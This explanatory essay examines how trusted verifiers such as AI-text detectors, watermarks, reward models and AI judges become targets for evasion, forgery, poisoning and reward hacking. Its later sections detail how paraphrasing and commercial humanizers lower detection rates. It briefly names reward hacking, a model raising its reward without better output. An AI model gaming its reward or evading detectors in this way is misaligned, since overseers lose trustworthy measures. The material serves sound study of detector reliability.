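# When trusted verification systems become targets for deception

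## What verifiers are and how their errors are measured

A verifier is any tool that judges items and whose verdicts other people or systems act on. The item may be an essay, a photograph, a piece of code or an answer to an exam question, and the verdict may be that it is real or fake, safe or unsafe, right or wrong. Universities, online platforms and AI developers rely on such tools because they have far more material than people can check by hand. When a verdict has important consequences, someone benefits from making the tool get it wrong.

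In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in an essay for a history course. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a program that checks student work, which gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor reported him for misconduct and said the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby. An academic integrity officer ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Newsday. Newby's parents ran the same essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

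Newby sued, and the judge, Randy Sue Marber (2026), annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* because of how the university had reached it. An email from the professor had undermined the accusation, and Newby had no adviser. The officer had ignored the two contrary results and then ruled on the appeal against his own decision. Marber did not decide whether AI wrote the essay.

Turnitin's score had no effect on Newby until a professor reported it and an officer accepted the report. So it makes sense to think of a verifier as a test plus the people or systems that act on its result. The test's power depends on reliance, the share of cases in which its verdict decides what happens. Adelphi maintained that the professor had also weighed other things. At Washington State University, which used the same software, a detector result alone was not enough to convict a student. In *Cancellation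 of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) told the university's instructors that a third of hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had brought only a detector result.

### The kinds of verifier

Turnitin's tool is a detector, which checks the content itself for signs that AI made or altered it. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared the main kinds of text detector. Some measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and stock phrases. Others are neural networks trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. A third kind measures perplexity, which is how unlikely the sequence of words is according to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable. A chatbot can also be asked directly, but this did worse than the trained networks in their tests.

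A watermark is a hidden signal added to content when an AI system generates it, so that a matching decoder can recognise the content later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for images, which adds an invisible pattern to the finished picture and had by then marked over ten billion images and video frames. The decoder detects only the watermark, so it cannot recognise the output of a generator whose owner never added one.

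A provenance credential is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how people edited it. C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains a standard for these records. The record is stored alongside the content as metadata, which Gowal and colleagues point out is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove. A file without a credential could therefore be a fake or a genuine photograph that lost its metadata in an app.

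The other three kinds judge AI systems rather than media. A monitor watches what an AI system does or computes and flags misconduct. A reward model scores the outputs of another model, called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise its scores. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers, either in testing or as the source of reward in training. When a score serves as the reward, reliance on it is close to total because the training process acts on each score automatically.

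### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to turn it into a verdict by choosing a threshold above which an item is flagged. The score is easy to misread because the same percentage can stand for different quantities. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and lists what the number might be: the probability that AI wrote the essay, an estimate of how many of its sentences look AI-written, a rank against a reference collection, or a raw model output rescaled to look like a percentage.

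Once a threshold is set, two rates describe how the verifier behaves. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of items it should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items it should not flag that it flags. For an AI judge, the dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer, so its FPR is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A reward model that only outputs scores has no threshold and therefore no FPR. Its error is the gap between the score and the quality the score is meant to represent.

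Raising the threshold lowers both rates, or at best leaves one of them where it was. An institution can buy fewer false accusations by missing more AI text, but it can't remove both errors by moving the cut-off if human and AI writing overlap. Schnell gives the standard result for the simplest case, in which half the texts are human and half AI-generated and the detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text:

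smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if every text is as likely to be produced by one source as by the other, and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector gets 5% of texts wrong. The formula doesn't specify the TV for real essays, which depends on the writers, the AI models and the length of the text, since a longer text can carry more evidence.

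### Why one summary number misleads

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random AI-generated item above a random human-made one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less useful for deciding whether to accuse a student, which requires a threshold.

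*Detecting the Machine* contains an extreme example. Baidya and colleagues trained a DeBERTa-v3 network on one collection of human and ChatGPT answers, then tested it on another collection whose AI text came from a different model. The AUROC was a respectable 0.876, but the accuracy was 57%, when guessing would get 50%. The network still tended to rank AI text above human text, but it gave human text an average score of 0.85 out of 1. Since it caught nearly all the AI text, the accuracy implies that it also flagged about 85% of the human text.

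A better threshold would help there, but it won't always help. AUROC averages performance over every possible FPR, including rates that no school could tolerate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tries to correct this with a version that gives low FPRs more weight. The alternative is to set the FPR at a tolerable level and report the TPR there. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) did this at an FPR of 1%, using 1,800 human texts and four fairly small open AI models. Its results show that the two measures can rank detectors differently. On text that the models wrote directly, the detector Fast-DetectGPT had a slightly better AUROC than another detector, Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983), but caught slightly less at 1% FPR (91.2% against 93.5%).

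The discrepancy was larger when the models rewrote human text. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was still 0.874, nearly the same as DeBERTa's above, but it caught only 30.8% of the rewritten texts at 1% FPR. A university that set this limit to keep false accusations rare would miss more than two thirds of the rewritten texts, which someone who read only the AUROC would not expect.

The more items a verifier checks, the lower its FPR must be. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at an FPR of 0.1%, and they expect decoders to run on most of what people share on the web. At that rate, a billion unmarked images would produce a million false alarms.

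### What a flag is worth

TPR and FPR measure how often a detector flags essays whose authorship is already known. A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the essays that AI wrote.

If a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1% checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it will flag 70 of the AI-written essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 89% of its flags will be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written, the same detector will flag 7 of them and about 10 of the 990 human essays, so only about 41% of its flags will be correct and most of the writers it flags will be innocent.

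Schnell works through a detector that catches more and also accuses more, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Put on the same scale, the four cases look like this:

| TPR / FPR | AI-written, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 1% | 100 | 70 | 9 | 89% |
| 70% / 1% | 10 | 7 | 9.9 | 41% |
| 95% / 5% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 95% / 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

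A flag multiplies the prior odds that an essay is AI-written by TPR divided by FPR. For the 70% detector that factor is 70, so odds of 1 to 99 become 70 to 99. For the 95% detector it is 19. The FPR deserves most of the attention when a flag is an accusation. In the case with 10 AI essays, raising the TPR from 70% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags from 41% to 50%, while halving the FPR to 0.5% would increase it to 59%.

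Even a low FPR can produce many false flags at a university. Washington State ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024, and Davis estimated that a 1% FPR would mean about 1,485 false flags. That estimate is slightly too high because the rate applies only to human-written work. If a tenth of the assessments were AI-written, the figure would be about 1,340. The university cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026.

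### Whose false positives?

The best current detectors may well wrongly flag less than 1% of human writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three detected nearly everything that AI models wrote from a basic prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author.

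Zero out of 495 is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.6%, and perhaps more, since the passages came from only 99 authors. Those authors were well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, who are not the people most likely to face a misconduct hearing. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and the average FPR was 61.3%. Those detectors are old, and another team that built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test, found no disadvantage for non-native writers. A detector's FPR depends on the population it is tested on, so a figure from one population may be badly wrong for another.

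Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, turns this into a general argument. An assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, so the detector has to work for every student, including those whose prose resembles AI output. Any detector that judges single essays and catches a useful amount of AI text must therefore falsely accuse some of these students, at a rate set by how much their writing overlaps with AI output. Garland argues that better engineering cannot remove this limit. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how high the minimum rate of false accusations is, and Epoch AI's numbers suggest that it is very low for some kinds of writer.

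A detector's false positive rate also depends on which uses of AI the rules allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI lightly edit abstracts from 2013 to 2015, well before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. Those flags are correct if the rules forbid any use of AI, but if the rules allow help with language, as many do, they are false accusations, at a rate far higher than vendors advertise. Changing the detection threshold can't settle whether such editing should count as a violation.

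Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions start by deciding how much harm they are willing to cause. In the procedure described in Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*, the institution sets a "policy cap", the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, and then chooses a threshold that meets it. At a strict cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only tool in their 2025 comparison that met the limit without losing accuracy. Setting the cap before the threshold seems right. However, the rate of false accusations can meet the cap on average and still be much higher for one group of students, so the institution would have to check the rate on writing like that of the people it will judge.

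### Five ways to exploit a verifier

Researchers mostly measure a verifier's error rates on items that nobody has tailored to the verifier. People who want a particular verdict will tailor items to get it, or attack the verifier itself.

People can evade a working verifier by changing an item so that the verifier misses it, as when a student rewords AI text until the score drops. They can also forge the signal it looks for, for instance by putting an AI generator's watermark on a genuine photograph so that the decoder reports it as AI-made. Someone with access to the data used to build a verifier can poison it, perhaps to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Training a model against a verifier can produce reward hacking, in which the model's measured reward rises while the quality of its output stays flat or falls, even if nobody intends this.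 A person facing true evidence can also exploit general doubt about what is real by claiming that the evidence is fake, without attacking any verifier. Researchers call the benefit that person gains the liar's dividend.

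## Why a trusted verifier attracts attack

The case for expecting such attacks rests on four claims:

1. People or systems act on a verifier's verdicts.
2. A wrong verdict is therefore worth something to someone.
3. People will invest in producing a wrong verdict when it is worth more to them than it costs.
4. Users who trust a verifier drop other checks that could have caught its mistakes.

If these claims are all true, a verifier will be less accurate once people rely on it than it was before. We don't need an experiment to show that people act on verdicts, or that some of them would profit from a wrong one. But the claims that attackers weigh gains against costs and that users stop checking are about behaviour, and could be false.

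### When an attack pays

An attack on a verifier earns something only if it produces the wrong verdict and that verdict decides the outcome. Someone who cares about the average return will therefore attack when:

reliance × chance of success × gain > cost

Suppose an attack costs $50, works 30% of the time and gains $1,000 when the verdict decides the outcome. If the verdict always decided the outcome, the attack would bring in $300 on average. At 10% reliance it brings in $30, which doesn't cover the cost. The attack becomes profitable once reliance passes about 17% (50 ÷ 300), so an institution that goes from 10% reliance to 20% makes it profitable without changing the tool.

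Users rely more on a verifier each time they drop one of their other checks. They may also rely on one verdict more than the other. A university might demand other evidence before it punishes a student whose essay a detector flags, but never recheck an essay that the detector passes. This policy protects students against false accusations but does nothing to discourage evasion.

The cost in the formula is the cost per use, which falls when attackers reuse their work. An attack that costs $5,000 to build loses money if it is used only once, because one use earns at most $300. Over 100 uses, it costs $50 per use, as in the example above. Over 1,000 uses, it costs $5 per use, and a reliance of 1.7% is enough to make the attack worthwhile. Attackers have more chances to reuse their work against a verifier that many institutions share, and a popular benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is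 tempting to tamper with for the same reason.

The builder can also sell the attack. This happened with code-signing certificates, which let Windows confirm who published a program. Certificate authorities, the companies that issue them, first check the publisher's identity. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched underground forums and found four leading sellers of certificates to malware authors. An ordinary certificate cost a few hundred dollars, while one that required a stricter identity check, and that Windows trusted more, cost a few thousand. One seller's online shop took $16,150 in 104 days. Buyers' requests and sellers' advertising suggested that much of the demand came from the need to get past SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns users about programs with no reputation.

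Buyers could spread that price over many files. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228,206 malware files that carried certificates from publicly trusted authorities. The files shared 11,797 certificates, an average of about 19 files per certificate. A $300 certificate used that often would cost about $16 per file, though this is only a rough guide to what attackers paid because some of the certificates were stolen. Authorities had revoked fewer than a fifth of the certificates in the collection that had signed malware.

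### Classification as a game

Spam filtering is the classic example of a verifier whose opponents adapt to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models it as a game between a filter and a spammer. Getting a message through has a value to the spammer, but every change to the message has a cost. For example, an advert that is edited too heavily stops selling the product. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would fool the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth.

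One experiment tested this on 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. A simulated spammer then added innocuous words to the spam, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 for each message that got through. The filter missed all 481. It still wrongly blocked only 2 genuine emails, as before, so someone who tracked only complaints about lost mail would not have noticed the change. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

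Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the attack, and it missed only 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. But that filter had exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, which a real defender would not have. The simulated spammer also knew everything about the standard filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic, but they found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

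Law-abiding people may also try to game a verifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better, and starts counting books in admissions. Books are cheap, so parents can fill an attic with them. In the formal version, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change the features it measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance at a cost of less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

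Hardt and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy, which they word as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." The law is a good warning, but it doesn't always hold in their model. The number of books is a useful clue as long as nobody buys books to get into the school. It stays useful even after the school announces the rule if the books cost more than a place is worth.

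Jury can sometimes compensate by raising the cutoff, but defending a verifier this way puts part of the burden on honest people. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 20 more to get a place. A cutoff of 50 would admit everyone with 30 or more. Raising it to 70 would admit exactly the intended families, but those with 50 to 69 books would have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

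For costs with this simple structure, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless the widely held belief that P ≠ NP is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies predictions that change the behaviour they predict, also describes the general problem as intractable.

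Keeping the rule secret would help only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were well off.

### Scores, seals and padlocks

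A welfare programme in Colombia provides some of the best evidence that people weigh the gain from a false verdict against its downsides. The government had municipalities interview poor households, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people. Local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at 47.

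The break was larger in places with close mayoral elections, where an extra vote was worth more to the politicians in charge. It was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where cheating was riskier, though Camacho and Conover call that evidence only suggestive. The recorded scores mostly matched what the formula would give for the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the system had mostly falsified the answers rather than the calculation.

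Website seals are closer to the verifiers people use today. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

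Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without the seal. A seal is evidence of honesty only if honest sites are more likely to have it than dishonest ones, and here dishonest sites were more likely to have it. The result held when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

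TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules also dealt with privacy and did not restrict adware or the volume of email, so it could have applied them faithfully and still certified sites that most visitors would dislike. That is a fair defence of the process, but visitors took the seal as a broader sign of safety. A dishonest site could benefit from that belief for at most $7,999 a year, with little risk of losing the seal. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

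Edelman also predicted that the certified sites would get worse over time, as bad sites took advantage of the reputation good ones had built. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Because 28 sites are too few to show much, the rise after 2000 is better evidence, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by how they behaved years later.

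In theory, people should learn to ignore a seal like this, and then nobody would pay for it. Edelman attributes its survival to users who learn slowly or never learn, so a false verdict can keep its value as long as enough people still believe it.

The browser padlock had far more users. It meant only that the browser's connection to the site was encrypted using the HTTPS protocol, not that the site's owner was honest. But in a 2017 survey by the security company PhishLabs, reported by Krebs on Security (2018), more than 80% of respondents thought the padlock showed that a site was legitimate or safe.

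Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords. At first, few had the padlock that browsers showed for HTTPS. PhishLabs examined 54,631 phishing sites from the third quarter of 2017 and found that almost a quarter used HTTPS, up from less than 3% a year before, according to Global Security Mag's *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*. A year later, the share was 49%.

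Some of this would have happened anyway, because the whole web was moving to HTTPS at the time. But TechSpot's *More phishing websites are using HTTPS to appear legitimate* reports that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox rose from 45% to 65% in about a year, while the share of phishing sites using it rose roughly eightfold, which general adoption can't fully explain. Ordinary pages still had the padlock more often than phishing sites did, so in 2017 it was probably still weak evidence of honesty, but it later lost that value. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* recounts that when Google announced in 2023 that it would drop the icon from Chrome, more than 99% of pages loaded in Chrome used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites.

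In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for a password, and within a few months the share of phishing sites with HTTPS had tripled. Netcraft's *Phishing sites react promptly to new browser changes* suggests that fraudsters may have been reacting to the warnings. It also suggests that the owners of hacked websites, which phishers often use, may have switched to HTTPS themselves. TechSpot reported that about as many phishers were setting up their own HTTPS sites as were hacking existing ones, so both explanations are probably partly right.

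Even phishers who obtained their own certificates may have cared more about avoiding the warning than about showing a padlock. Free certificates had also removed most of the cost. Both changes fit the formula, since the warnings made HTTPS more valuable to phishers just as it was becoming cheaper. But they also make it hard to tell how much of the rise was due to people's trust in the padlock.

There is less evidence that users who trust a verifier drop other checks. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Of those who saw a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. Later, 89% of all respondents misinterpreted the padlock in some way. The padlock made people more willing to buy, but it's less clear that it made them neglect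 other checks, and no real money was at stake.

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS. But in another experiment they cite, everyone entered their banking password even after the researchers had removed the padlock, which suggests that many people had never checked it. Institutions may behave differently from individual users. The Adelphi officer ignored two contrary detector results, but this one case can't show how often institutions drop other checks.

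### Objections

Attackers may choose their targets only for the money. Phishers imitate banks because banks hold people's savings, and they would do so whatever icon the browser showed. The formula allows for this, since a verifier that guards nothing valuable isn't worth attacking however much people trust it. The disagreement is over whether reliance matters when the potential gain stays the same. In Colombia, the benefit was the same insurance throughout. While residents believed that an interview alone made them eligible, many local politicians held more interviews around elections. After people realised that the score decided eligibility, scores began to bunch at the cutoff. The manipulation shifted to whatever people thought decided eligibility. But the release of the scoring formula also made cheating easier, so the change can't be attributed to reliance alone.

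Many verifier failures are accidents. If Newby wrote his own essay, as he maintained, Turnitin made a mistake without being attacked. Ordinary image compression can erase the traces that some tools use to identify an AI image generator, according to a University of Edinburgh study. Marc Juarez, a co-author of the study, nevertheless expects any accountability tool to become a target. Accidental errors are present from the start, and careful testing can measure them. Attacks add errors that tend to favour people with a stake in the result, as when scores bunch on the eligible side of a cutoff.

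Most people never attack a verifier, and some respond by meeting its standard. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve or fake it. They mostly improve when improving is easy and fake it when improving is hard. Changing the pass mark in the model alters who improves and who fakes, but not this pattern. A university could therefore discourage cheating by making honest work easier, for example with more help for struggling writers, as well as by making AI text harder to hide.

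But a few attackers can do a lot of damage in the cases that matter. Take the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%. Suppose that half of the students who used AI disguise their essays, and that 30% of the disguised essays the detector would have caught now get past it. Only 50 people in 1,000 have attacked, and overall accuracy falls only from about 96% to 95%, but the share of AI essays that get through rises from 30% to about 40%. The problem is worse with spam or malware, because nearly everyone who sends it has a reason to disguise it.

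The most serious objection is that some heavily trusted verifiers, such as the mathematics behind code signing, have held up. Malware with a signature copied from another program usually fails the Windows check, and Zhao and colleagues say that forging a signature by exploiting weak cryptography has been largely impractical since Microsoft dropped an old algorithm in 2013. Successful attackers steal a publisher's secret key or deceive a certificate authority about who they are. Proof checkers, which check every step of a mathematical proof, have also largely held up.

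BBBOnLine, a competitor of TRUSTe, also did better. It examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to prove that its members were better than average, but they were clearly not worse, as TRUSTe's were. However, the process was slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its seal may have been less tempting to dishonest sites partly because fewer people knew it.

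Greater reliance on a verifier gives people more reason to attack it, but its accuracy will fall only if they can find an attack worth the effort. Where no known attack is, as with well-made digital signatures, the verifier can remain as accurate under heavy use as it was when tested beforehand. Attackers may then turn to a weaker part of the system, such as the people who check identities.

### How this differs from automation bias and drift

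Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It doesn't require an attacker. In the padlock survey, many respondents read too much into the icon even though the shop was legitimate. Automation bias doesn't change a verifier's error rate, but more of its errors get through because people don't question them. It also makes people rely on the verifier more, which gives attackers more to gain by fooling it. An institution could test for automation bias by giving staff some verdicts it knows to be wrong and counting how many they accept, but this wouldn't reveal whether anyone outside was trying to fool the tool.

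Drift is a change in the data that would have happened without the verifier. A detector trained on the output of last year's chatbots may do worse on this year's, even if nobody is trying to evade it. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. To tell drift from a response to the verifier, it helps to have similar data from a setting where the verdict has no consequences. For Colombia, Camacho and Conover looked at the distribution of scores in ordinary household surveys, which decided nobody's benefits, and found no break at 47. A break caused by a change in the economy should have appeared in the surveys too.

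Retraining on recent data is a reasonable response to drift, but an attacker can adapt to the retrained version. When Dalvi and colleagues had their filter and spammer take repeated turns, the two never reached a stable state. The spammer added words that the filter associated with genuine email until the filter stopped treating them as signs of genuine email. When the spammer switched to other words, the filter went back to its earlier treatment of the old ones, so the spammer could use them again.

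## Evasion of content detectors

Evasion means changing an item so that a working verifier misses it. Detectors also miss some unaltered items, but those misses don't count as evasion. In tests by Perrone and Romano, for example, Fast-DetectGPT failed to flag about 9% of the unaltered AI text. To measure evasion, researchers run a detector on original and altered versions of the same items and compare the true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate.

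The altered item must also still be useful to the person who altered it. A student could get past an AI detector by handing in a page of random words, but would fail the assignment. A good study of evasion therefore measures how the change affects the item's usefulness as well as the detector's score.

### What text detectors measure

Many text detectors measure how predictable a passage is. A language model goes through the passage and gives a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

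perplexity = exp(−average log probability per word)

Baidya and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions. The median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. A perplexity of 11 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11 equally likely words. In a second collection, with AI answers from Mistral-7B, the medians were 40 and 18. Perplexity alone distinguished human from AI answers with AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.93, and larger scoring models were not consistently better than small ones.

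Raw perplexity also depends on the subject, because a passage about something obscure is hard for any model to predict. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are designed to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the passage with the alternatives a model would likely have produced in the same places. Binoculars divides the perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another model.

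Other detectors learn from examples labelled as human or AI. The labels don't specify which differences matter, so the detectors may learn general habits of AI writing or quirks of one chatbot. Baidya and colleagues trained one system on a list of measurable features. Two of the most useful were how much perplexity varied between sentences and how often the text used phrases typical of AI.

These detectors rely entirely on a text's wording, so rewriting can affect their results. The effect depends on who wrote the original and who rewrites it. A model that rewords AI text mostly replaces one predictable choice with another, and it may add patterns of its own. When a model rewords a person's text, it keeps the person's facts, names and order of ideas. A model writing freely would probably have chosen different ones, so the result can remain fairly unpredictable even when most of the wording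 is the model's.

### What rewriting does to detection

Perrone and Romano built their benchmark to separate these two cases. The human texts were 150 to 500 words long and came from news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, every AI model produced a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of its own new text. For the rewrites, Perrone and Romano told the models to keep the meaning and change the wording where possible, but did not mention detectors.

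The table shows the share of texts that three detectors flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. RADAR's developers trained the detector to resist paraphrasing.

| Detector | AI text, unaltered | AI text, reworded by the same AI | Human text, reworded by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older detectors flagged less than 3% of the texts in every column, so they can't tell us much about rewriting.

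The middle column applies to a student who has a chatbot write an essay and then asks it to reword the result. Rewording lowered the TPR by only 2 to 13 percentage points.

The last column shows a much larger drop, but as with the lightly edited abstracts, whether the texts that got through count as misses depends on the rules. If a university only requires that the ideas and facts be the student's own, Binoculars was right to pass 85% of these texts, and the 15% it flagged are false accusations. The benchmark's FPR of 1% doesn't include these false accusations, because Perrone and Romano calculated it on human texts written without any AI help.

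The last column may not involve evasion either, since many people ask a chatbot to improve their English without thinking about detectors. But someone could do the same with a copied article to hide the copying from plagiarism software, and these results suggest that an AI detector would usually miss it too.

Perrone and Romano don't attribute the whole of the large gap between the last two columns to who wrote the original, because the models also changed the human texts more heavily. The average edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for the human texts and 0.35 for the AI texts. If the models had reworded the AI texts as heavily, detection might have fallen further. A lighter rewrite seems less likely to have made the human texts easier to catch, because it would have kept more of the person's wording.

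Baidya and colleagues took 200 AI answers from each of two collections and had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite them twice. The first, light rewrite varied sentence lengths and made the tone more informal. The second, heavier rewrite removed formal transitions and lists and added some deliberate imperfections. The researchers then ran five trained detectors on each version, comparing the AI answers with 200 human texts from the same collection.

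Light rewriting mostly made the AI text easier to detect, raising the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection. In the tenth, the AUROC of a DistilBERT network fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues write that there were no exceptions. They attribute the increases to the rewriting model adding its own patterns to those already in the text. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

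Heavy rewriting evaded detection better, but only partly. It lowered the AUROC of four of the five detectors in both collections. On the ChatGPT answers, the RoBERTa network's AUROC fell only from 0.990 to 0.962, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.990 to 0.857. At its standard threshold, DistilBERT flagged 67.5% of the AI answers, down from 99.5%.

Those figures could overstate or understate how well detectors catch rewritten text. Baidya and colleagues didn't report how much of it the detectors would have caught at a low FPR. That share could be much lower than the AUROC suggests. The rewriting model was also very small, and a current one might have followed the instructions better. But an institution would probably use a better detector than these. Methods designed to evade detectors can reduce detection far more than ordinary rewriting does, even when the detectors were trained to resist paraphrasing.

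### What "humanizers" do to the text

Several companies sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 of them using the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard. The leaderboard had run each tool on 33 AI-written texts, including essays, emails and news articles, and recorded how seven commercial detectors scored the rewritten versions.

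The seven detectors' average probability that the rewritten text was human ranged from 13% for the least effective humanizer to 96% for the most effective. Someone who buys a humanizer may therefore get almost no protection from detection.

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the rewritten text was still accurate. They wrote a program that checked whether it kept the source text's numbers, dates, names and quoted passages. Twenty of the source texts contained at least one of these details, and each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of those texts.

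This is less serious than it sounds, because most of the changes were to quoted passages, which the program counted as altered unless they reappeared word for word. Only 6 of the 15 passages were statements by named people. Others were text such as sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, where rewording does little harm. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes to numbers and names, the share of texts with a change ranged from 11% to 58% across the 11 tools and was at least 20% for 10 of them.

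The exact rates are uncertain because there were only about 20 texts per tool. AI systems rather than people checked the program's accuracy, and it made some mistakes, including some that hid real changes. In one rewrite, advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" became advice to take it easy the day before, and the program missed the change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

Tools used to evade detectors can alter numbers or names in a text, and these errors may give a student away to a teacher who checks the facts. Evasion and accuracy were not clearly related across the 11 tools. The tool that evaded detectors best changed numbers or names in the largest share of texts, but the two that evaded worst still altered details in about half.

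A rewrite that helps text evade one detector can also make it easier for another to detect. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used 92 passages by US federal agencies, AI rewrites of them in a deliberately stereotypical AI style, and versions of those rewrites processed by an open humanizer. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars barely distinguished the AI rewrites from the human originals, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.54. The humanizer made the text easier for both to detect, raising the AUROCs to 0.69 and 0.65.

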